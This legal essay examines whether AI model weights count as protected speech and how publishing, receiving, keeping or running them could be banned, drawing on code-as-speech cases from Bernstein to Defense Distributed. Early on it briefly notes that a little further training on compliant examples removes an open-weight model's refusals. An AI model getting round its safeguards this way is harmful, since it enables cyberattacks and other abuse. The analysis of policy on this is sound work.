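# Are AI Model Weights Protected Speech, and Can Possessing Them Be Banned?

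## Model weights and the four acts a ban could forbid

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Together with the software that runs the model, they determine its output for a given input, such as its answer to a typed question. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, running the models on their own servers and selling access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run on their own hardware. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese.

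A developer cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it. Hedlin notes that users can also often remove the guardrails that stop a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. Most calls to restrict open weights stem from these two facts. Much of the AI industry publicly opposed such restrictions in July 2026, as Masnick (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Governments have considered banning particular kinds of code, such as strong encryption, but they never came close to outlawing open-source software as such. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that outright prohibition is now a real possibility for AI.

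In the United States, a ban would face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and the Fourth, which limits government searches. The strength of those challenges depends partly on what kind of thing a weights file is and partly on what the law forbids people to do with one.

### A model made of three numbers

Take a very crude junk-mail filter. It looks at two facts about a message: how many exclamation marks it contains, and how many times the recipient has written to the sender before. The filter multiplies the first count by 0.8 and the second by −1.5, adds the results, and then subtracts 0.2. If the total is above zero, the message goes to the junk folder. For a message with three exclamation marks, from someone the recipient has written to once, the sum is:

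(0.8 × 3) + (−1.5 × 1) − 0.2 = 0.7

So the message is junk. The weights of this model are 0.8, −1.5 and −0.2. (Engineers call the last one a bias, but it sits in the same file and the word "weights" usually covers it.)

A training program produces those numbers without anyone choosing them. It starts with arbitrary values, tests them on thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and after each mistake adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the mistake smaller. Training ends when the mistakes stop shrinking, and the final numbers are the weights. Anyone who holds the file can change them again. For example, changing −1.5 to −3 gives the same message a score of −0.8, which sends it to the inbox. People can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model in much the same way. A little more training on examples of compliance changes some of the numbers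 so that the model stops refusing.

A language model does this kind of arithmetic on an enormous scale. The software converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition (with some simple steps in between), and produces a score for every fragment of text that might come next. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

A fairly modest language model can easily fit on a cheap memory stick and run on an ordinary laptop. Such a model has 7 billion parameters, or weights. Storing each weight at 4 bits allows only sixteen possible values, but this coarse rounding does surprisingly little harm to the model's performance. Seven billion weights at 4 bits each take up 28 billion bits, which is 3.5 gigabytes at 8 bits to the byte. Real files are slightly larger because they also store the scaling factors used in the rounding.

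A model with a trillion parameters takes about 500 gigabytes at the same precision. It still fits on a pocket-sized drive, but running it at a useful speed takes specialised hardware. A law aimed at that hardware would therefore affect people's ability to run the largest models, but not their ability to keep copies.

### Source code, object code, data and outputs

Nobel and colleagues split an AI system into components that include computing power, training data, source code and weights, each of which a developer can open or close separately. They object to how arguments about "open AI" tend to treat the whole system as a single unit. The legal arguments also depend on the differences between components, because courts have had decades to consider some of them but almost no time to consider weights.

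Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as Python. In the junk-mail filter, it would be the few lines that tell the computer to count, multiply, add and compare. Programmers read each other's source code, correct it and teach from it. A program called a compiler translates source code into object code, the binary instructions that a processor carries out. Hardly anyone reads object code, although a specialist can.

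Training data is the material a model learns from, such as the sorted messages for the filter or a large collection of text for a language model. The weights are not a compressed copy of this data in any ordinary sense. A language model with a 3.5-gigabyte file has commonly learned from several terabytes of text, a thousand times as much or more, so the file cannot hold most of the wording. Some passages do survive, and a model can reproduce them word for word.

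Outputs are what the model produces when somebody runs it. Lawmakers have legislated much more on outputs than on weights. By August 2026, 46 states had made AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material a crime, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026), a memorandum for a legislative committee. A person can break those laws with an image file, without having a model.

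Weights fit none of these descriptions. No human writes them, and no processor executes them. Software uses them as numbers in its calculations. Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". "Instructions" is a bit loose, because in the filter the instruction is "multiply" and 0.8 is only the number to multiply by. But this doesn't weaken his argument much, since his point is that nobody uses the file to tell another person anything.

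A rival essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. The disagreement is over whether a weights file is expressive (it communicates something to people) or merely functional (it makes a machine do something). A file can be both, as source code is.

### What the First and Fourth Amendments restrain

The First and Fourth Amendments restrict federal and state governments, not private companies. A website that hosts AI models does not violate the First Amendment by deleting a model its managers find distasteful. A storage company that looks through customers' files for its own reasons does not conduct a Fourth Amendment search. This changes if officials compel a company to act or make it their agent.

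When someone challenges a law under the First Amendment, a court first asks whether the law burdens speech. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational link between the law and a legitimate aim, and nearly every law passes. If it does, how sceptical the court is usually depends on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. The North Dakota Legislature memorandum gives the standard account. A content-based law singles out speech for its subject or message. It faces strict scrutiny and survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral law applies regardless of what anyone is communicating. It faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than it needs to. A few categories, such as obscenity and child sexual abuse material, fall outside these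 protections, and a state may ban them for their content.

The test a court applies often decides the case. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law against putting sexual material harmful to minors on commercial websites. It kept the law on hold because filtering software on home computers would probably protect children while restricting adults less. In June 2025 the Court considered a Texas law that addressed the same worry by making pornography sites check their visitors' ages. This time it treated the burden on adults as incidental, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

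For conduct that mixes speech with something else, courts use a version of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his military draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Under the *O'Brien* test a law that restricts such conduct stands if:

1. the government has the constitutional power to pass it;
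2. it furthers an important or substantial government interest;
3. that interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression; and
4. the incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

Later decisions relaxed the fourth element, so that a law need only avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary, even if a less restrictive law was available. The third element usually determines whether a court applies this test or strict scrutiny. The government wanted draft cards intact so that the draft would run smoothly, and that interest was the same whether or not O'Brien burned his card in protest. If the government's interest had been in silencing the protest, the Court would have applied strict scrutiny.

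A ban on every model above a certain size looks content-neutral. A ban on models that criticise the government is content-based. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* denies that weights are necessarily a form of human expression, but even it accepts that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. A ban on models that can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is harder to classify. Its supporters would describe it as a rule about a capability, but the capability is producing text on a particular subject, and a rule that targets a subject is roughly what "content-based" means.

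Under the Fourth Amendment, a search is a government intrusion on property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy, such as a police officer opening the files on someone's laptop. A warrant is a judge's written authorisation to search. To get one, the police must swear to facts that amount to probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime, or an item that is itself illegal, in the place they want to look. The warrant must also describe that place and the things to be seized, which lawyers call particularity. The police can search without a warrant in some cases, the simplest being when the owner consents.

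All of this assumes a crime. Proof that someone has a set of weights gives the police no reason to search that person's computer while possession is legal, but it may be enough for a warrant if possession becomes a crime.

### Publishing, receiving, keeping and running

"Banning open weights" could mean forbidding any of four acts, and each raises a different constitutional question.

**Publishing** is releasing weights to the public. A publication ban either forbids this or requires the developer to get a licence first. The legal question is whether posting the file counts as speech. If it does, a licensing rule resembles a prior restraint, which is a rule that stops speech before it happens, and courts are especially suspicious of those. Enforcement is comparatively simple because publishing happens in the open, so officials can detect it without searching anyone's home.

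**Receiving** means downloading a copy, which raises the question of whether the recipient has rights too. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, an advocacy paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Bartholdi (2026) argues that recipients do, because Supreme Court decisions recognise a right to receive information regardless of its source. But his argument is about AI outputs, and someone who downloads weights receives several billion numbers that will be used to produce text later. To apply his argument to weights, a court would have to agree that the right to read a model's outputs includes a right to possess the model.

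A legislature can also restrict receiving by penalizing the supplier rather than the recipient. The Minnesota House's *New law bans access to nudification technology* describes a state law, in force since 1 August 2026, that prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" pictures (make fake nude images from them). The act's text, from the Minnesota Legislature, sets a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

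**Keeping** means having a copy, regardless of what one does with it. A possession ban would make the weights contraband, an item that is unlawful merely to possess. States can ban possession of at least one kind of file, since *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed them to punish the private possession of child sexual abuse material. The Fourth Amendment matters most for keeping, because the police may have to search a person's computer to find a copy. A download may leave a record with the website that supplied it, but a copy from a friend's memory stick leaves no record with any company.

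Tennessee has come closest to banning possession of models. Since 1 July 2025 it has been a crime there to possess, distribute or produce software or digital tools designed to create sexual material involving minors, according to the Tennessee Courts' *Juvenile Legislative Update 2025* (2025). Possession is a Class E felony, the state's lowest felony grade, and distribution is a Class C felony, according to NewsTalk 98.7's *Legislation Cracking Down on AI-Generated Child Porn Signed into TN Law*. The offence doesn't mention weights. It would probably cover a model trained solely for this purpose, but probably not a general-purpose model that a determined user could misuse. The filed version of the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 769* (2025) pointed courts to evidence of design such as the defendant's own statements, how the seller advertised the tool, and its legitimate uses in the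 community.

**Running** is using the weights to produce outputs. The question is how much protection a tool gets when people use it to write, read or think. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that tools for expression get some protection, but less than speech itself, and that many uses, such as designing proteins, involve no expression. A ban on running weights would also overlap with existing laws. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not a model wrote the email.

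Training a model is a separate act, and a state can forbid it without forbidding any of these four. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 211 (SB 110)* (2026) outlawed using images of children with the intent to train an AI model to produce abuse material. Someone who later downloads the finished weights has not committed that offence.

As of December 2026, no federal or state law is known to punish a private person simply for holding the published weights of a general-purpose model, and no court is known to have decided whether weights are speech. In late October, Vagle (2026) called the question unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but advised lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway. The nearest recent ruling came in February 2026, when the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected a challenge by Defense Distributed,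 a company that wants to share files for 3D-printed firearms. The court held that computer code can be protected speech, but that the company had not brought enough facts to show that its code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026).

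## When courts have treated computer code as speech

No court has ruled on weights, so lawyers on both sides argue from cases about ordinary computer code. The earliest concerned encryption. Until the late 1990s, American export rules listed strong encryption software alongside weapons, and officials counted posting a program on the internet as an export because a foreigner might download it. Programmers who wanted to publish had to ask the government first. Several sued, and judges had to decide whether the First Amendment covers a file that a computer can run.

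Most judges have said that computer code can be speech. Most of them also upheld the restrictions, because the government was worried about what the code would do rather than what it communicated.

### The book and the disk

In 1994 an engineer called Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption source code printed at the back. The department said the book needed no licence. When Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, the department classed the disk as a "defense article", which needed a licence.

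A person could read the code on paper or on disk. *3D Printed Speech* (Huang, 2022) recounts Karn's point that the code on the disk included comments, which computers ignore and only humans can use. In 1996 a federal trial court in Washington assumed without much discussion that the code was speech, but ruled for the government. It treated the export rule as content-neutral and applied the *O'Brien* test, because officials feared that foreign intelligence targets could use code more easily from a disk than from paper, and that fear had nothing to do with the ideas in the code.

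The distinction between the book and the disk makes sense only if the government is regulating how easily people can run the code, since anyone could scan or type the printed code onto a disk. The case, *Karn v. Department of State*, has little authority today because a trial court's ruling binds no other court. While Karn's appeal was pending, the president moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court sent the case back without deciding it.

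### What Bernstein held, and how the case ended

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code along with a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission for both (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Bernstein sued in February 1995 and won repeatedly over the next four years. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. She found the State Department's licensing rules unconstitutional that December and the Commerce Department's replacement rules unconstitutional in August 1997 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

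Ross's paper *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* summarises Patel's broad reasoning as the claim that source code is a language and therefore, by definition, speech. Patel extended this even to object code, because she saw compiling a program as merely translating it into another language.

In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one, on narrower grounds. It held that encryption software, in source code form and as cryptographers use it, is expressive. The panel relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code for purposes such as stating hypotheses precisely and checking each other's work. It held that the licensing scheme was therefore a prior restraint, and that it was unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants too few procedural safeguards.

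The panel expressed no opinion on object code, because it had no evidence that people used object code to express anything. That lack of evidence matters for weights, which people read even less than object code. The panel also said it was not holding that all software is expressive, and that much of it surely is not. Judge Bright, who joined the majority, wrote separately that source code also controls computers and gets no First Amendment protection in that respect. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption source code was essentially a tool for building an encryption machine.

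The slogan that grew out of the case, "code is speech", is therefore much broader than what the panel said. Rozenshtein offers a more accurate replacement, that being code doesn't stop something from being speech.

The panel's opinion also lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. Three years later the government's lawyers objected, in *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, that Bernstein was citing a decision that "no longer exists".

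Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, but the record of the case shows no settlement. In January 2000 the Commerce Department exempted publicly available encryption source code from licensing. The larger panel never sat, and on 11 April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel, according to Bernstein's online list of filings, *Bernstein v. United States*. Bernstein amended his complaint in 2002 to argue that the looser rules still restrained him. At a hearing that October, a government lawyer assured Patel that regulators did not want researchers at conferences "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm", according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003).

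In July 2003 Patel gave judgment to the government because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning that he faced no injury real enough to sue over. The Clearinghouse dates the ruling to 8 July, but the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* gives 28 July in a passage that appears to quote the court. The press did not report the ruling until October, when McCullagh (2003) wrote for CNET that the case had ended quietly. On his website, cr.yp.to, Bernstein attributes the dismissal to ripeness, a related doctrine under which a court declines to decide a dispute that has not yet fully developed. Either way, Patel never decided whether the current rules were constitutional. The best-known opinion treating code as speech has no legal force, and Bernstein lost his case, though the rules had been relaxed.

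### Courts that found speech and upheld the law anyway

*Junger v. Daley*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in 2000, is the broadest ruling treating code as speech that is still binding. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence to export the same chapter electronically.

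In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it called an "expressive means" of exchanging information and ideas about programming. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They did not ask for evidence of how programmers used code of this kind. They accepted that code is also functional, but thought a court should consider this when deciding whether the government had justified its rules. They chose intermediate scrutiny for that decision and sent the case back without saying whether the rules would pass. Huang notes that they doubted whether the evidence so far supported the government's national security argument. *Junger* remains binding on federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

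A few months later, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, decided *CFTC v. Vartuli*. The defendants sold a program that watched currency prices and told users when to buy and sell, and they advertised it as a system to obey without second-guessing. The federal regulator of futures trading said they had to register as trading advisers, and they argued that this requirement was a prior restraint on speech. The court disagreed. It reasoned that a user who follows the program's signals mechanically is not weighing what somebody has told him, and compared him to a link in a circuit. The defendants' argument would have been much stronger if they had sold a newsletter for readers to think over.

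The Second Circuit built on this in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The website of Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted the source and object code of DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools for breaking copy protection. Judge Krause explains in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the *Corley* court sorted the uses of code by audience. The First Amendment never protects code a programmer uses to give orders to a computer. For code used to communicate with a program's user, as in *Vartuli*, protection depends on whether the user's mind has to process the message. When programmers share code with each other, the court presumed that both source and object code are speech, because a trained person can get information from either.

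Corley still lost, because the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order to take DeCSS down. It reasoned that the statute applied to the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a DVD, and that this capacity is not speech. Someone has to click a mouse first, but that didn't matter, because a human action on the way to a result does not make the result more expressive.

In a criminal case from the same period, *United States v. Elcom*, a trial judge in California was even more willing to treat object code as speech. According to Huang, the judge called it one more translation of speech into a different language. The judge still refused to dismiss the charges against the company, which had sold software for removing restrictions from electronic books.

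The D.C. Circuit reached a similar result in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022). Matthew Green, a computer scientist, wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for getting around digital locks. A second plaintiff, the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, wanted to sell a device that would let people edit protected video. Both challenged the same copyright act. The government conceded that writing and sharing code counts as speech, and the court agreed, citing *Junger* and *Corley*. But it refused to block the law while the case continued. Because the statute targeted the act of getting around digital locks, regardless of what the code expressed, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and thought the government would probably win. In 2024 it also rejected the argument that the law was unconstitutional on its face. *Green* is still good law in the D.C. Circuit, but its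 statement that code is speech carries less weight because the government conceded the point.

The government's record in these cases is therefore much better than the slogan suggests. It won under intermediate scrutiny in *Karn*, *Corley* and *Green*, and in *Vartuli* it didn't need to justify the registration rule as a restriction on speech. Under the *O'Brien* test, wanting to stop people from running the code usually counts as an interest unrelated to expression. The exception is *Bernstein*, which the government lost mainly because its licensing system let officials refuse for almost any reason. A legislature could avoid that defect with clear criteria, deadlines and quick court review, and still restrict the same code.

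### Files that print a gun

The next cases concerned files for making objects. In 2012 Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed in Texas, and on 5 May 2013 it posted files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Three days later the State Department warned Wilson by letter that the files might be technical data under the arms export rules, and that he should take them down immediately while officials reviewed them (quoted in Blackman, 2020, *The Right to Code and Share Arms*). Defense Distributed complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies had appeared on other sites.

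Blackman, a law professor who represents Defense Distributed, argues that design files are like blueprints. A computer-aided design (CAD) file describes shapes and sizes, but it cannot control a printer. Someone has to use another program to "slice" the design into thin layers and choose settings that determine whether the print succeeds. He argues that this involves enough human judgement to distinguish the files from the trading program in *Vartuli*. The government replied that it was regulating what printers do with the files, and that any effect on speech was incidental. *Corley* gives the government a fair answer to the slicing point, because software can do most of the slicing and the user's remaining choices are about plastic and temperature, not about any idea in the design.

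The company sued in 2015 and asked for an order letting it publish the files during the case. The trial court refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit agreed by two votes to one without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that waiting would only delay the company if it later won, while files published in the meantime would stay online for good even if the government later won. It said that protecting constitutional rights would ordinarily be the highest public interest, but that national security might outweigh it here. The dissenting judge would have treated the files as speech, citing *Corley*. The full court voted nine to five against rehearing the case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in January 2018.

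In July 2018 the State Department reversed course and agreed to let the company publish. State attorneys general sued to stop the settlement, and Blackman describes arguing four emergency motions in four courts within five days. He won three, but losing the fourth blocked the deal nationally. Thousands of people had downloaded the files in the meantime. In January 2020 the government issued a rule moving most files of this kind to the Commerce Department's control, though posting ready-to-print code for a gun's frame or receiver would still need a licence. A federal court in Seattle blocked the move for 3D-printed gun files that March, and the Ninth Circuit lifted the block in April 2021. No court in the Texas litigation decided whether the files were speech.

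### The New Jersey ruling

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed for publishing the files to state residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute to anyone in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient has a manufacturer's licence. The offence covers only distribution, so merely keeping such a file does not violate it.

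A dispute over which court should hear Defense Distributed's challenge delayed it for years. A Texas judge transferred the case to New Jersey, the Fifth Circuit ruled the transfer unlawful and asked for the case back, and the New Jersey court refused to return it. In 2023 the New Jersey court dismissed the claims because the complaint didn't explain what was expressive about the files. The company declined the court's offer to let it add the missing facts.

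The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. Writing for the court, Krause agreed with the older cases that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that courts may not assume that it does, because all code is functional and some of it is nothing else. Whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of code that the law burdens involves communicating ideas. Krause listed five things for a court to look at:

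1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how people use it in context;
3. who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
4. its purpose, whether that is to perform a function, express an idea or both; and
5. what, if anything, it communicates.

The court did not say how to weigh these against each other, or how much expression is enough.

Defense Distributed had argued that its files were information, and that the Supreme Court had called creating and sharing information speech. Krause answered that the decisions it cited had depended on other facts, such as a law's bias against particular messages. She thought the files were better compared to aeronautical charts, which convey plenty of information but have been treated by courts as products, more like a compass than a book.

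She then found two gaps in the complaint. It listed a variety of file formats without identifying which ones the New Jersey law restricted. The law plainly didn't cover a text file about federal firearms legislation, for example. The complaint also asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", without saying what ideas any of them conveyed. The court therefore never decided whether a printable gun design is speech, what level of scrutiny would apply, or whether New Jersey's law would survive it.

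Readers have interpreted the ruling in nearly opposite ways. The gun-control group Everytown had backed New Jersey in the case, and its legal arm published *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). Bloomberg Law reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection. Everytown's title overstates the ruling, since a company with a better complaint could still invoke the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's reading is right for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, where no binding precedent had established that code could qualify for protection. The ruling is less favorable to anyone who was relying on *Junger* elsewhere.

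### Kerr's padlock

Krause took her main argument against *Junger* from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the decision in 2000. Kerr asks the reader to imagine someone who has designed a new kind of padlock and wants to explain how it works. The best way is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart. The padlock is then an expressive means of exchanging information about padlocks, which is what the Sixth Circuit said about source code. By the same logic, robbing a bank teaches people about bank robbery, and kicking someone in the shins conveys the concept of doing so. If a thing counts as speech whenever it can teach people about itself, then everything counts, and the First Amendment no longer distinguishes speech from conduct.

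I think this objection to the Sixth Circuit's sentence is hard to answer. Krause added that a musical score has no purely functional use, because playing music is always expressive. Code does have such uses, since a ransomware program can lock up a hospital's records without communicating anything.

The best reply is that a court should first accept that code which communicates is speech, and then let the government point to the code's function to justify restricting it. Blackman and Flores (2026) argue for this approach, citing *Junger*, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear Defense Distributed's case. Dangerous code can still be regulated this way, as it was in *Corley*, but the government has to give its reasons.

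This reply alone doesn't answer Kerr's padlock objection, because he can ask why padlocks shouldn't get the same treatment. *Bernstein* provides a way to distinguish them. People write source code partly for each other, in a notation designed for human readers, with comments that the machine skips. Cryptographers had shown the Ninth Circuit that they used source code to argue about cryptography. Locksmiths don't make padlocks to communicate with each other. With this distinction, the reply works for source code, but it now depends on evidence of how people use a given kind of code, which is close to what Krause demanded.

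Courts still disagree mostly about who has to prove what, and when. Under *Junger*, someone who wants to publish source code gets past the first stage almost automatically, and the state must defend its law. In the Third Circuit, the publisher must first set out facts showing expression, and a vague complaint ends the case before the state has to justify its law. Blackman and Flores say this difference decided their clients' case. They also report that a federal trial court in Florida adopted Krause's five factors within two weeks and denied temporary relief to another plaintiff whose pleadings lacked the facts to apply them.

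New Jersey at first waived its right to answer the petition. On 24 September 2026 the justices asked for a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). At the start of December the Court had not said whether it would take the case.

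## Whether model weights express anything

Cryptographers persuaded judges that source code can be speech by showing that they wrote it for each other to read. The publisher of a large language model can't show the same of the weights, because a training program produces them and hardly anyone looks at them. Lawyers who want the First Amendment to cover weights need another argument, and the main one starts with the model's training text.

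Most of the debate dates from 2024. In February of that year, the Commerce Department asked the public what, if anything, the government should do about open-weight models. Civil-liberties groups replied that restrictions might be unconstitutional, and law professors then responded to their arguments.

### The argument against protection

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. No human writes weights.
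2. No human can read them.
3. People use them mainly to instruct a machine.
4. Publishing them therefore fails the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which asks for an intended message that the audience is likely to understand.

The test for whether conduct is expressive comes from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). Spence, a college student, taped a peace symbol to an American flag and hung it upside down from his window. Days earlier, the United States had sent troops into Cambodia and the National Guard had killed four students at Kent State University. The Court overturned his conviction for misusing the flag because he meant to convey a particular message and passers-by were very likely to understand it. Someone who uploads a model's weights, which are several billion numbers, without comment seems to meet neither condition.

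Rozenshtein set out most of the argument in April 2024. He printed the Python code for a toy model next to its weights and pointed out that anyone with basic Python could follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could make nothing of the weights. He accepts that speech and non-speech lie on a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but puts weights comfortably at the non-speech end. In a later Lawfare essay, he, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield applied the argument to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor later vetoed. They applied the *Spence* test directly and concluded that weights "will almost never be the expression of any human being".

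*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches the same result by comparing a model to a skyscraper. The drawings for a skyscraper's lift shafts and fire exits carry ideas from architects to engineers, but the shafts themselves are functional and get no First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train and run a model are probably protected, since engineers write them, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses, whereas nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. Both want governments to be able to restrict dangerous AI. A summary page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, describes the legal analysis as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise (*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark, 2025).

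*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich 2026), a conference presentation from April 2026, makes the most recent version of the argument that sharing weights is conduct rather than speech. It describes weights as "predominantly functional" and adds that security researchers treat them as valuable assets that thieves might steal. The point about theft doesn't help the argument much, because people also steal unpublished manuscripts, which are speech.

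Several of these writers rely on a comparison between model weights and object code that is weaker than they suggest. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the panel only said it had no evidence on the subject. Rozenshtein praises courts for not calling object code speech, although the court in *Corley* presumed that object code is speech when programmers share it with each other.

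### The argument for protection

The fullest reply came in July 2024 from Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) distinguishes an AI system's algorithms from its weights. Algorithms are instructions, and for half a century courts have let governments restrict instructions for making drugs, evading tax or arranging a murder, usually under the *O'Brien* test. Weights are data, and in a language model they represent a body of writing that people selected. Paradis argues that if the writing is speech and selecting it is expressive, the weights deserve at least as much protection as the writing and the selection.

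Mark and Scher would protect the algorithms but not the weights, whereas he would apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on the weights and a weaker standard to restrictions on most algorithms.

Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided earlier that month. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how social media companies could remove or demote their users' posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive, even when the company applies its standards through algorithms. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the curation of a training set differently. He argues that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts and one trained only on MSNBC transcripts would answer the same political question very differently, and that the difference would come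 from an editorial choice.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) supports treating weights as speech without relying on curation. Pharmacies sold records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies used reports based on them to plan sales visits. Vermont barred the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor consented. In a similar case, an appeals court had called such records a commodity with no more claim to protection than beef jerky. The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law and said that creating and sharing information is speech. But it didn't decide whether prescribing records might be an exception, because the law would have failed either way for targeting particular speakers and a particular message. The Third Circuit made much the same point against Defense Distributed.

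A prescribing record at least conveys a fact, such as that a certain doctor prescribed a certain drug forty times. It is harder to say what a weight conveys. Rozenshtein considers a comparison to the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer, which is also tedious to read but which the First Amendment may well protect as scientific data. He answers that people use weights mainly to run a model and seldom as a description of anything.

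The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, organised a joint letter with Mozilla warning the Commerce Department that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. In its own comment two days later, CDT (2024) conceded that weights are closer to a database than to code and that people cannot understand them directly. It acknowledged that this might matter, because earlier courts had cared that programmers could read source code. But it argued that weights are still "uniquely" expressive, because they reflect the characteristics of a vast amount of human language or imagery and anyone with the right software can "read" them by running the model.

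The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein in the 1990s, still relies on his case. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic shut the models down to comply. EFF objected, arguing that code is still speech. It admitted that AI models "raise new questions" but did not try to answer them. The controls it opposed also restricted access to a company's service rather than publication of a file. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks those who defend frontier AI as protected expression need to get beyond "'code is speech' copium", and he wants test cases on the question.

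Even if Paradis is right that weights are speech, it doesn't follow that every law restricting them would face strict scrutiny. He says a limit on the size of language models would, just as a law on the resolution of images or the tone of music would. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court agreed that music is protected expression but still upheld New York City's control of the sound system at a Central Park bandshell. It applied a more lenient test because the city cared about noise and sound quality rather than what anyone was playing. A cap on parameters that applies to every model, whatever its training data, looks more like a limit on volume than a ban on a song.

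### Who writes the weights

Developers choose the training data, the goals of training and the kinds of answer to reward, though they don't choose the individual numbers in the weights. Photographers similarly choose the subject, the light and the moment and leave the rest to the camera, and photographs are plainly expressive. Paradis, whose doctoral thesis dealt partly with curating data, says the popular picture of a robot eating the internet leaves out a great deal of judgement.

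Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, the TechFreedom paper on the right to receive information, goes further, comparing these choices to those of a newspaper editor or a parade organiser. He rejects as legally wrong and unworkable the approach of Justice Barrett, who wondered in *Moody* whether a person has really made an expressive choice when a company hands its moderation decisions to an AI tool. But his argument is weaker for published weights than for outputs, because anyone can retrain a published model to produce the opposite outputs, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control over how it answers.

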